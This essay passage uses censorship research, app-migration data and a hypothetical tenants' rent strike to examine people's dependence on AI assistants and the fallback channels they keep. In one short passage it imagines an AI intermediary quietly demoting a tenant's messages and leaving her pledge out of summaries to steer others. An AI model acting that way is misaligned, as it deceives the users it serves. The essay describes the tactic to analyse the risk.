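China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites. People can get around it with a VPN (virtual private network), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave students in Beijing such a tool to see whether they would use it to read blocked news.

They recruited 1,807 students at two universities and followed them for 18 months. The random assignment excluded the 331 who already used a VPN or a similar tool. About two-thirds of the others received a free subscription to a fast service that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

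Among students who received only free VPN access, 55% activated it, even after repeated reminders. In the same experiment, 86% of the students who won a free video-streaming account activated it within a week. Fewer than 5% of active VPN users regularly visited foreign news sites, and these users as a whole spent more of their time on Google, YouTube and Facebook.

Other students received the free access and four months of encouragement. For the first two months, newsletters told them about foreign news sites and how these often covered sensitive events differently. This had little effect on what they read. For the next two months, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. They began reading the site and kept reading it for the remaining year of the experiment, after the payments had stopped.

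The lasting increase averaged 3.4 minutes a week, including students who never activated the tool. By comparison, Chen and Yang note that paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes. When the free access ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

Fear doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since prizes of $2.50 would hardly have overcome it. About 69% of the students also said they did not completely trust the central government. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of the blocked news. After reading it for a while, they trusted foreign outlets more and were willing to pay more for access.

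Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look". His experiment suggests that telling them isn't enough, because the newsletters alone changed so little. So the tenants might do better to try their fallback once, with a short meeting in the lobby, than to pin up a notice about it. But every encouraged student got the newsletters before the quizzes, so the newsletters may have helped prepare them.

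Once the encouraged students had the habit of visiting the New York Times site, they used it most during important news. They spent 157% more time there than usual in the week that newspapers published the Panama Papers, leaked files about offshore companies. A tenant who already looks at a second group chat may likewise read it more closely in the week the rent goes up.

The students' knowledge didn't spread far. A student was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about a sensitive event correctly if her roommate actively read foreign news and knew about the event. In Chen and Yang's model, censorship would still work if far more students had free access, but the whole student population would become informed if all of them also got the encouragement. These results probably understate how far Ben's discovery would spread, because neighbours have more reason to share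 news of a rent strike than roommates have to discuss offshore companies.

### Small obstacles and sudden blocks

The political scientist Margaret Roberts studied why so few people get around the Great Firewall when they could. In *Censored* (Roberts, 2018), she argues that a government benefits from censorship that people can evade. One method, which she calls *friction*, is to make information slower, more expensive or more annoying to reach, for example by slowing a website or moving a page down the search results. People already have more to read than they have time for, so most go elsewhere.

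In a 2015 survey of urban residents in China, 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of those users knew that the Firewall existed and that people could get around it. That is 31% of all respondents, but only 5% of all respondents had ever got around it, or about one in six of those who knew. The others mostly said that they didn't know how, had no reason to, or found it inconvenient, and few mentioned fear.

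In contrast, people who could see the censorship often paid more attention to what was censored. In an experiment by Roberts, readers who saw a notice that the article they wanted was blocked were more likely to keep looking for information on the topic, and afterwards they supported internet regulation less. In another comparison, social media users whose posts censors had removed were more likely to go on writing about the same subject than similar users whose posts stayed up. Some of Chen and Yang's students also spent more time reading The Economist when they realised that the Firewall had blocked it.

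Roberts's explanation, in the Monkey Cage interview *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), is that a visible block signals that the government has something to hide. A visible block can also interrupt a habit, as China's block of Instagram did on 29 September 2014, a few days after large protests began in Hong Kong. Roberts and William Hobbs studied what Instagram users did next.

Hobbs and Roberts looked at Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After China blocked Instagram, the number of people posting each day fell by almost half, but 53% carried on, which required getting around the Firewall. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download ranking in a day. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimate that 8 to 16 million people evaded the block to keep using Instagram. People who tag their location aren't typical users, but the download rankings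 also suggest that many people evaded the block.

Most of these people wanted their photos back, but once past the Firewall they also used other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts from China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. Almost 80% of the accounts the new users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, yet by their second day the new users were discussing Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Hobbs and Roberts call this a *gateway effect*, because people who learn to evade one block can then reach everything else the Firewall blocks.

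This fits Roberts's finding about small obstacles. People are more likely to switch to another channel if a block is sudden, if they can't easily replace what they lost, and if they don't expect punishment. China blocked Google more gradually, slowing it for years before cutting it off completely in 2014. By then many users had presumably found a substitute.

An AI intermediary could copy the slower method by moving Ana's messages one place further down the inbox each week. Leaving her out of the summaries might divert people even more effectively than friction, because a slow website annoys the reader, while a summary that omits her pledge still saves Ben time.

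### Moving from one app to another

People can switch to another channel quickly when everyone loses one at once. On 4 October 2021, a faulty configuration change took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for nearly six hours. The next day, Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, claimed that his messaging app had gained over 70 million new users during the outage (Reuters, *Telegram founder says over 70 million new users joined during Facebook outage*, 2021). Savov reports that Telegram rose 55 places to top the US iPhone download chart, and that Signal also announced millions of new users (*Facebook outage sends millions of new users to Signal and Telegram*, 2021).

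Both companies were reporting their own success, and opening a new account doesn't prove that someone used it to talk. Still, WhatsApp users all knew that the others had lost it too, which helped with the first and last steps on the tenants' list. The third step was harder. Mobile Marketing Reads quotes a post in which Signal admitted that some people weren't seeing all their contacts.

Those seventy million people were also only 2% of the 3.5 billion who had lost their usual apps. Many of the rest already had Telegram, used ordinary texts or waited. If twelve of the forty households install Signal during an outage, only 66 of the 780 pairs of households can use it to talk. If six install Signal and six install Telegram, only 30 pairs have a new app in common.

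A scandal is less effective than an outage at getting people to switch channels. In January 2021 WhatsApp announced a privacy policy describing the data it shared with Facebook, and many users objected. Users appeared to be leaving in large numbers. S&P Global (2021) reported that Telegram gained 25 million users in 72 hours, compared with about 1.5 million a day in 2020.

Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* describes a study of WhatsApp users that Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose did afterwards. About 26% had wanted to switch because of the new policy, but only a quarter of those succeeded, and 0.5% of all the users studied uninstalled WhatsApp. Switching was hard because their friends were still on WhatsApp, other apps worked differently, and people disliked losing control over which contacts were on which app.

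A user who tried to leave WhatsApp for Signal and ended up with both apps still gained a second channel. Ben can check what he sees on WhatsApp against Signal without deleting WhatsApp. This works only while he and his contacts keep opening Signal.

Russia has forced a much larger migration. Its communications regulator restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, then tightened the limits in stages, on WhatsApp from November and on Telegram from February 2026. It did not restrict Max, a messenger launched in March 2025 that the government promotes. The table gives average daily users over the age of 12, as measured by the research company Mediascope and reported in the business newspaper Vedomosti's *Max стал вторым по размеру аудитории мессенджером в России* (2026) and *Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России* (2026).

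| Messenger | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | about 70 million | 30.3 million | 23.6 million |
| Telegram | 74.3 million | 72.2 million | 35.4 million |
| Max | 42 million | 61.5 million | 69 million |

By June, WhatsApp's daily audience had fallen to about a third of its December level, and Telegram's to a little under half. In March, 76.5 million Russians opened WhatsApp at least once, more than twice as many as used it on an average day, so many people were using it only occasionally. They could still receive a message from Ana, but they might not read it until after the rent was due.

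Another count gives a different result for Telegram. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reports figures from the analytics company Digital Budget, which counts monthly users on Android phones. By its count, Telegram grew from 91 million to 114 million users in the year to September 2026, while WhatsApp fell from 82 million to 57.9 million. Mediascope's count also shows a large loss for WhatsApp. Mediascope removed its messenger figures from its site in early October, so outsiders will find it harder to resolve the discrepancy over Telegram.

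There are signs of a gateway effect in Russia too. Kommersant's *Сети не пустеют* (2026) reports that Instagram's daily audience grew by 19% between January and May 2026 and Discord's by 21%, although Russia had blocked Instagram in 2022 and Discord in 2024. One industry executive thinks more people were using tools to get around blocks and so returned to services they had lost. Content or features may also have drawn people back.

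In the Russian case, tens of millions of people switched when their channel stopped working, but they moved to the one the state wanted them to use. A switch therefore shouldn't always count as a success for redundancy. A controller who can't read or alter an independent channel might only have to make it unreliable and keep his own working well.

### What people did without Facebook

Some people who lose an online channel turn to the people around them. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 Facebook users in the United States and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Among those who would do it for less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and let the others carry on as usual. The four weeks ended just after the November 2018 midterm elections.

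Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average person. People spent less time on other online activities too, rather than switching to other websites. They watched more television alone and spent more time with friends and family. They reported slightly higher wellbeing, and several weeks later they were still using Facebook less than the comparison group.

They also knew less about the news, so the extra time with friends and family evidently didn't replace all the information they had got from Facebook. Tenants who quit their app might likewise see more of each other but still miss what was happening in the landlord's other buildings. In the experiment, most of each participant's friends stayed on Facebook. An outage could have different effects, because if a whole building lost its app, everyone in it would have time to talk on the same evening.

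### Leaving an assistant people like

On the fourth step, studies of state censorship may make switching look harder than it would be for Ben. He chose his assistant, and no police force stops him from trying another. Opening a rival's free app is easier than finding a VPN, and a company usually can't slow down its competitors' websites.

But the Beijing students had a free tool that took a minute to install, and most still didn't use it to read the news, though they already knew that their government censored the internet. The WhatsApp users who stayed in 2021 had read about a specific practice that they disliked. Ben has seen no sign that his assistant leaves anything out, and it has helped him with his taxes and his boiler. He has less reason to look elsewhere than the students had, and more to lose by leaving.

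The strongest reason to expect more from Ben is that he cares about his rent. He could lose his home if he is wrong about the refusal, whereas foreign news rarely made an immediate difference to a student's life. People in China did look harder when they urgently needed information. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes a jump in VPN downloads after a chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect early in the pandemic, and people who came for news of the virus also came across unrelated political information.

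An emergency can therefore send people to a second channel even if they don't suspect the first one, but only if they know there is an emergency. The residents of Tianjin could hear the explosion, and Ben will notice a letter raising his rent. But he may not learn that twenty-four other households want to refuse unless he goes looking for that information.

None of these studies tested whether people leave an assistant that quietly distorts what it tells them. The evidence on censorship probably applies best where a government gives the assistant its instructions, since that government can also block rivals and punish people who use them. It applies less well to a company in a competitive market, which would lose customers if its assistant became noticeably worse. To keep them, it would have to keep the assistant good at nearly everything and distort very little.

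## How convenience lets offline channels fall out of use

An assistant that is good at nearly everything can also weaken people's other channels without distorting anything, because people stop needing those channels. Ben used to ask Carla which day the bins went out and the retired plumber on the second floor about noises from his boiler. Now he asks his assistant, which answers immediately, even at midnight. This saves him a few minutes each time, and he has no reason to feel he has lost anything. But after two years, he and Carla only nod to each other on the stairs, and the plumber has changed his phone number. If a tenth of Ben's working numbers go out of date each year and he never updates them, about 59% will still work after five years.

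Channels that a company runs can disappear altogether. As people use a service less, its provider earns less from it and may raise the price or cut back, which drives away more users. Eventually the provider closes it. Reviving it then costs much more than keeping it would have, because the equipment is gone and the people who knew how to run it have retired. This can happen even if everyone involved wanted the service to survive.

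### Time spent with other people

Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey phone people and ask what they did the day before. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that average time spent socialising fell over twenty years from 45 minutes a day to 35, and from an hour to 35 minutes among 15- to 24-year-olds.

The pandemic doesn't explain all of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) gives an average of 41 minutes for 2015, so about four of the ten minutes had been lost before the pandemic. The other six were lost between 2015 and 2025, and the figures for those two years can't separate the pandemic's effect from the older trend. People haven't returned to their earlier habits, though. On an average day in 2015, 38% of people socialised. The share was 30% in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Latest time use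 survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* (2025), and still 30% in 2025.

The whole decline since 2015 comes from fewer people socialising on any given day. Those who did socialise spent about 108 minutes at it in 2015 and 117 in 2025, calculated by dividing the average time for everyone by the share who socialised. Close friendships may therefore be holding up better than the overall averages suggest, but a rent strike depends more on brief contact with many neighbours.

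The survey leaves out much of that brief contact. It records only a person's main activity, so a chat while folding laundry counts as housework, and dinner with friends counts as eating. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 also left a six-week gap in the latest data, though that is unlikely to explain a fall of eight percentage points.

Europeans have changed in a similar way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2025 that people in its European member countries met friends in person less often than in 2006 and contacted them remotely more often.

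This decline was under way long before AI assistants existed. The share of Americans who socialised held steady between 2024 and 2025, when chatbots were spreading quickly. Leisure time spent on games and computers, which includes social media, rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day between 2015 and 2025, but the survey can't show whether it replaced time with friends.

Research on the early internet gives some reason to doubt that convenient online channels displace offline contact. In the 1990s, Robert Kraut and colleagues gave families in Pittsburgh computers and internet access. At first, heavier internet users talked less with their families and grew lonelier. When the researchers followed up a few years later, most of these effects had faded, and a newer group of computer buyers seemed to become more socially involved as they used the internet.

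Keith Hampton and Barry Wellman studied a new suburb near Toronto where some homes had a fast connection and a neighbourhood email list, while others were still waiting for them. On average, connected residents knew roughly 25 neighbours by name, and the others knew eight. Connected residents also used the list to organise against the developer who built their houses.

The reassuring results from the early internet may not carry over to AI assistants. An email list connects neighbours to each other, but when Ben asks his assistant about the boiler, he gets an answer without talking to a neighbour.

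### Asking an assistant before a colleague

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that tested whether chatbots affect people's contact with each other. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation, such as personal ones. Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation significantly affected loneliness or how much people socialised. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

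That second result is a correlation. Heavy use might have made people withdraw, but lonely people might also turn to a chatbot more, or a bad month might lead to both. The random assignment can't settle this, because the trial compared ways of using a chatbot and had no group that went without one. Participants averaged about eleven messages a day, and the trial lasted a month, which is a short time to lose touch with a friend.

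Work offers a clearer example of people replacing each other with an assistant, because employees used to need colleagues to answer their questions. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that employees now took such questions to Claude first. One said that 80–90% of his questions went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to her less often, though she thought they got better answers and learned faster.

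These employees may have lost less contact than the percentages suggest. The one who sent most of his questions to Claude also said he asked far more questions than before. If he used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty in total, sending 80% to Claude still leaves ten for his colleagues, and sending 90% leaves five. About half of the staff reported no change in how they worked with their teams. Another employee said he depended on his team 80% less, but that the remaining 20% was crucial and he still went to talk to them.

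Anthropic's staff are a poor guide to most workplaces, as the company acknowledges. They get new models early, people with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to answer, and the survey wasn't anonymous. The answers also date from the time of Claude Opus 4, and more capable models have come out since. Some of that crucial 20% may now go to those models too.

One engineer compared his growing trust in Claude to the way he came to use Google Maps. At first he used the app only for routes he didn't know, then for the last mile of routes he mostly knew. Now he follows it on his daily commute, though he never had to decide to stop finding his own way.

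Some of his colleagues thought their fading skills would come back if they ever needed them. Others sometimes did a task by hand to stay in practice, even when they knew Claude could do it. Anthropic points out that people need these skills to check Claude's work. People need to know their neighbours for a similar reason. Ben can tell that a summary of Carla's message sounds unlike her only if he still knows how she talks.

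Employers can restore in-person contact by calling staff back to the office, as many large companies have done since the pandemic. Marketplace noted a slight drop in remote work in the 2024 data, but the return is far from complete. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that on days they worked in 2025, 70% of employed Americans did at least some work at their workplace and 35% did some at home. Even engineers who sit next to each other may still ask Claude before they ask each other.

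### How a service loses its last users

Suppose the tenants have a printed newsletter that costs £400 a year, and the households that take it share the cost equally. If all forty subscribe, each pays £10. The keenest household would pay up to £50, the next up to £49, and so on down to £11, so everyone subscribes.

Then an assistant begins to provide some of the same news, so each household is willing to pay £10 less for the newsletter. Nine households now value it at less than £10 and cancel. The price for the remaining thirty-one rises to about £13, so three more cancel, and this continues until twenty-five households are paying £16 each. If the assistant instead lowers the newsletter's value to each household by £12, every household eventually cancels, including the one that would still have paid £38.

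This is Granovetter's model of riots in reverse, since each household that leaves can give the next one a reason to leave. A service can therefore lose over a third of its users and survive, even though slightly more competition would have closed it.

Each household in the example considers only its own benefit from the newsletter. But a few readers who compare the newsletter with the app's summaries could expose tampering that affects the whole building. The newsletter can therefore close even if the tenants as a group would have gained by keeping it.

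*Denmark's postal reform*, written for the Universal Postal Union, a United Nations agency, reports that Denmark's letter volume also fell, by around 90% from the start of the millennium. The country sent 196 million letters in 2020, 147 million in 2023 and around 90 million in 2025. The volume fell by about 9% a year until 2023 and about 22% a year after that. If fixed costs had stayed the same, the fixed cost per letter would have more than doubled in five years.

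Denmark's letter service got worse as people used it less. Heise's *Letter delivery in Denmark to be discontinued at the end of 2025* reports that the number of letterboxes fell from 10,000 in 2010 to 1,500. A letter cost about €3.35 and took five working days to arrive. PostNord, the state-owned postal company, delivered its last letter on 30 December 2025. In its notice to customers, PostNord said it would concentrate on parcels, which Danes need more because they shop online.

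Convenience for individuals was only part of the reason paper mail declined in Denmark. Since 2014, Danish authorities have sent official letters digitally to everyone who isn't exempt, so the state was one of the large postal customers that moved away from paper. By 2023, an estimated 95% of citizens used digital mail.

Danes can still send letters, though, because a private company, DAO, delivers them across the country along with newspapers, magazines and parcels, which share the cost of each round. If the market fails to cover the whole country, the law lets the transport minister appoint an operator or put the service out to tender, but he hadn't needed to by mid-2026. A tenant in Denmark could still post a letter that no AI had summarised. But the letter service now depends on people continuing to order parcels and newspapers, since it would struggle to pay for itself alone.

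### Britain's phones move to the router

People in Britain will keep their landlines, but the lines will run on different equipment. Phone companies announced in November 2017 that they would retire the old analogue network, according to the government's guidance, *Moving landlines to digital technologies*. They planned to finish by the end of 2025 but moved the deadline, largely because some vulnerable customers rely on alarms that call for help over the old lines, as ITPro's *Time is running out to switch to digital phone lines* explains. Openreach, which runs most of the network, is due to switch it off on 31 January 2027. Virgin Media O2 and KCOM will follow later that year.

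UA.News' *UK minister urges operators to protect vulnerable subscribers* cites a letter from the telecoms minister saying that 1.4 million of the original 35.2 million old phone lines have yet to move to digital. Openreach now charges roughly twice as much for the old lines as it did in 2025. It may move customers who miss the deadline to a temporary service for essential calls, which costs more than a digital line.

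Most customers will plug their phone into their broadband router and notice little difference until the power fails. An analogue line carries a small current from the telephone exchange, enough to run a basic corded phone. A digital line carries none, so the phone and router stop working in a power cut unless the household has a battery or generator, according to the government's *UK transition from analogue to digital landlines*. A power cut in the tenants' building would once have disabled the broadband but left a corded phone working. Now it disables both, which raises q, the chance that one cause disables several channels at once.

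The change makes less difference to who could tamper with a call. The phone company, or a government that gave it orders, could always cut off or listen to an analogue call. But digital calls make it easier to put software between the callers. According to TechRadar's *Openreach*, the company's website lists smarter blocking of unwanted calls as a benefit of the switch. Like call screening on mobile phones, this blocking may also stop some calls that people want.

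A household can make up for the lost independence with a charged mobile phone from a different company, as long as the nearest mast still has power. That isn't much help to someone who has only ever used a landline.

The old network was also becoming harder to maintain. Computer Weekly's *Openreach puts a stop to copper for another million UK premises* reports that parts and skilled workers were increasingly hard to find, and that running the old and new networks side by side cost more. Infobae's *Reino Unido se prepara para desconectar millones de líneas telefónicas* (2026) reports that Norway and Spain have already closed their copper networks, and that the European Union wants all its members to do so by the end of 2035, with limited exceptions.

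### What it takes to bring a channel back

A lapsed channel matters less if people can revive it when they need it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue similarly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a society can delegate a great deal to AI without losing control, as long as it keeps institutions that can change the arrangement and a realistic way to replace the AI. In their view, dependence becomes permanent disempowerment only when people lose both their influence and any realistic way to restore it.

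Whether people can realistically return to an offline channel depends on how much time they have. If the rent is due in five days, Ben can still knock on Carla's door this evening, even if it's a little awkward after two years of only nodding to her. A Danish tenant might get a letter to the landlord's other buildings in time. Rebuilding an analogue phone network would take far longer, probably more than five years.

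People don't necessarily need the old channel back, though. The tenants need some way to reach each other that doesn't depend on the app, the router or the same company, and a cheap pair of two-way radios might serve better than a revived phone line.

Contact between people is the easiest channel to revive, because no provider can withdraw it. That also makes it the easiest to neglect, since people never receive a shutdown notice that would prompt them to get to know their neighbours.

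### Fallbacks that governments keep on purpose

Some governments pay to keep channels that would not survive commercially. Denmark compensated PostNord for its nationwide service from 2020, and the cost reached an estimated 150 million kroner ($23.4 million) in 2023. That is about $4 per Dane, which is cheap for a second way to reach everyone in the country. The cost would probably have grown as letters declined, and the state still pays for some services under the new system, such as delivery to blind people.

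Britain requires phone companies to take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available during a power cut. Guidance from the regulator, Ofcom, asks them to offer customers who depend on a landline a backup that lasts at least an hour. This covers most short outages, but a storm can leave a village without power for days. Ofcom's *Future of landline calls* says providers must also give vulnerable customers extra help with the move to digital landlines. The move affects more than phones, because the old network has over 300 known uses, including medical devices, according to the government's advice to councils, *UK transition from analogue to digital landlines*.

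Sweden asks households to prepare too. In November 2024 its civil contingencies agency began sending every home a new edition of a brochure on what to do in a crisis or war. It advises people to keep a radio that runs on batteries, solar power or a crank, and enough cash for at least a week. A basic radio might cost $30. Broadcasters also have to maintain transmitters with backup power, and banks and shops have to keep handling cash.

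A fallback can fail because the people at the other end have stopped using it. Many Swedish shops no longer take cash, so a household with a week's worth of banknotes may be unable to spend them. Norway addressed this problem directly in October 2024 by strengthening customers' right to pay in cash.

Radio did better when Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. Mobile networks failed in many places as their batteries ran down, and people gathered around car radios and battery sets for news. Some shops sold out of radios that afternoon, so many people evidently had none at home. But they could start listening within minutes of finding one, because broadcasters were already on air every day. A channel that listeners use only in emergencies can therefore work well if someone else keeps the transmitting side in constant use.

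People need to test an offline channel if no part of it is in regular use. Suppose a radio in a cupboard has a 2% chance each month of failing without anyone noticing, perhaps because a battery has leaked. If nobody touches it for three years, the chance that it still works is only 48%. If its owner tests it every three months and fixes any fault, the chance never falls below 94%. Sweden tests its outdoor warning sirens at 3 p.m. on the first Monday of March, June, September and December. These tests also remind people that their neighbours can hear the same siren.

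These measures protect people much better against a power cut or a foreign attack than against their own government. National radio and sirens work well for telling everyone the same thing at once, but listeners can't use them to reply, to find each other, or to announce plans of their own, such as a rent strike by forty tenants. A state that controlled both the AI intermediary and the broadcasters could mislead people through both.

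The tenants would have to maintain their own fallback. Meeting in the lobby for half an hour every month would take forty households a combined 240 hours a year, which is a lot for a precaution they may never need. If they met only to test the fallback, they would probably give it up within a year. They might maintain it with less effort by attaching it to something people want for its own sake, such as a monthly dinner in the courtyard, just as the Danish letters travel with the newspapers.

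## Network effects and market concentration

A dinner in the courtyard reaches only the people who live around it. To organise with tenants in the landlord's other buildings, Ana's group needs an app, and preferably two from different companies. But each tenant who deletes one of the apps makes it less useful to the rest.

Suppose all forty households keep Signal as a second app alongside WhatsApp. Signal is worth v × s to a household, where s is the share of its contacts who use Signal and v is what Signal would be worth if all of them did. The inconvenience of keeping it is c, which covers a second set of notifications and having to remember which app each contact uses. A household keeps Signal if v × s is at least c.

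Suppose v = 10 and costs are spread evenly across households from 0 to 8. When every household uses Signal, it is worth 10 to each, so even the household with the highest cost, 8, keeps it.

Now suppose WhatsApp's assistant sorts everyone's messages but doesn't work with Signal. Keeping a second app becomes more inconvenient, and the inconvenience ranges from 0 to 12 across households. The 17% of households with an inconvenience above 10 delete Signal. With 83% left, Signal is worth only 8.3, so households with an inconvenience above 8.3 delete it too, which leaves 69%. The next round leaves 58%, and the share keeps falling towards zero, even though five-sixths of the households would have kept Signal if everyone else had.

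A market *tips* when a service's lead attracts more users, which widens the lead, until nearly everyone uses that service. Which service wins can depend on their starting shares. If the cost of keeping Signal ranges from 2 to 8, so that nobody keeps it for free, the share in the next round is (10s − 2)/6, limited to between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for two buildings with identical tenants.

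| Round | Building that starts at 60% | Building that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

The dividing line is a 50% share of users. A short outage or a free offer can therefore have a permanent effect if it moves an app's share across that line. A controller who wants everyone on his own app only has to push the other app's share below 50% and wait for its remaining users to switch.

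The model weights all contacts equally, which makes tipping look more certain than it is. Ben cares about a few dozen people. If the forty households agree to keep Signal for building business, s stays near 1 for that purpose even if the rest of the city leaves. Small groups do keep unfashionable apps going for years this way. The agreement doesn't help them reach tenants they haven't met, who will be on whatever app most people use.

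AI could also lower c. An assistant that collected messages from every app in one inbox would make a second app almost effortless to keep, which might allow Signal to survive. But the same assistant would then summarise the tenants' messages from both WhatsApp and Signal, so they would rely on one intermediary even with two apps.

### When nobody wants to leave alone

Kulveit and colleagues expect network effects to make it harder to refuse AI altogether. As AI systems mediate more conversation and entertainment, people who don't use them will lose touch with others and with their shared culture. They suggest that some parts of culture may eventually be accessible only through an AI, much as people need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

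People who need a lawyer can usually choose among many, and the one they hire owes them loyalty and can lose her licence for betraying it. Dependence on AI would be much safer with the same protections. Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how much people now lose by opting out, but an experiment on social media measured something close to it.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. On average, users wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then asked how users valued a deactivation that covered other students at their university as well as themselves. The average user would have paid $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active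 TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off if the platform didn't exist.

Students' use of TikTok has been called a *collective trap* because each student uses it partly because being the only one without it is unpleasant. The time they spend on it is therefore poor evidence that they are glad to have it.

Tenants could fall into a similar trap with AI summaries. Once some of them use AI to write, the messages get longer, and the others need summaries to keep up. All forty might prefer a chat with short messages and no summaries, but a tenant who gave up summaries on her own would fall behind. They could escape by agreeing on a rule, such as one paragraph per message. This extrapolates from two apps that people use largely for entertainment. Students may resent TikTok in a way that people don't resent a tool that summarises minutes, and a messenger is harder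 to do without than either app.

### Meta removes its rivals from WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or a smaller assistant such as Luzia inside WhatsApp. The assistants connected through the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets companies link their own systems to the app. WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* cites a figure from OpenAI that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way.

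On 15 October 2025, Meta announced new terms that barred "AI Providers" from WhatsApp's business interface if AI was the main thing they offered. A travel company could still use AI to answer its customers. The terms, as published by 9to5Mac, let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which companies and services the ban covered. According to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*, Meta justified the ban by saying it had built the interface for businesses to talk to their customers, not to distribute assistants.

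The ban took effect on 15 January 2026. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity lost access to WhatsApp, leaving only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI. This was a common-cause failure for anyone who relied on these rivals inside WhatsApp for a second opinion, because a single change to Meta's terms removed three assistants made by competing companies.

Italy's competition authority imposed temporary measures on Meta in December 2025. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month, covering all of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy.

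Sources disagree about when the European Commission sent Meta its *statement of objections*, the document that sets out a regulator's preliminary case. The Commission's press release, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026), is dated 9 February. But its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, gave the date as 6 March in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), and The Brussels Times repeated that date in *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*. The February date must be right, because Meta replied to the statement on 2 March, according to the Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*.

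### A fee in place of a ban

Meta then replaced the ban with a charge, but only where the law required it to admit rivals. Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp* reports that Meta would charge €0.0572 for each reply an assistant sent to a user in Italy, starting on 16 February. On 4 March, Meta published a similar policy for the rest of Europe. Dataconomy reports that Meta offered access for 12 months, at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message depending on the country.

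These sums are small for occasional use but add up with daily use. A person who asked ten questions a day and got one message in reply to each would cost the provider about €15 to €40 a month. Few companies could offer a free assistant on those terms, but Meta would not have to pay these charges for Meta AI.

In April the European Commission told Meta that the fee seemed to have the same effect as the ban, and extended its investigation to Italy. On 9 June it ordered Meta to let rival assistants back within five working days, on the free terms that had applied before October 2025. According to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission found "at first sight" that WhatsApp had dominated the EEA market for consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023, and that Meta was abusing that position by closing an interface it had built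 for other companies and previously kept open. Meta can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

These findings are provisional, and the Commission could still decide that Meta broke no law. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission rarely intervenes this early, and Ribera said it last did so in 2019. She justified the order by the risk of tipping, since one assistant might have come to dominate the market before an ordinary investigation was over.

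*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. This complaint about who should pay to carry millions of messages is reasonable, but it would be stronger if Meta had first proposed a price instead of a ban.

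Meta took the case to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an order, but a court can suspend it. In 2001 the EU courts suspended an interim order against the data company IMS Health, and the Commission later withdrew the order.

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The order also requires Meta to keep *service messages*, the ordinary replies a business sends when someone writes to it, free for these assistants. This exemption has become more valuable since the order because Meta resumed charging businesses in general for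 service messages on 1 October, according to its *WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

### How much the order gives Ben

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July 2026, but only in the EEA, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Ben could now forward Ana's messages to ChatGPT without leaving WhatsApp if the tenants lived in Dublin, but not if they lived in London, which is outside the EEA.

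The rescue was quick by the standards of competition law, yet Europeans had still gone 179 days without ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

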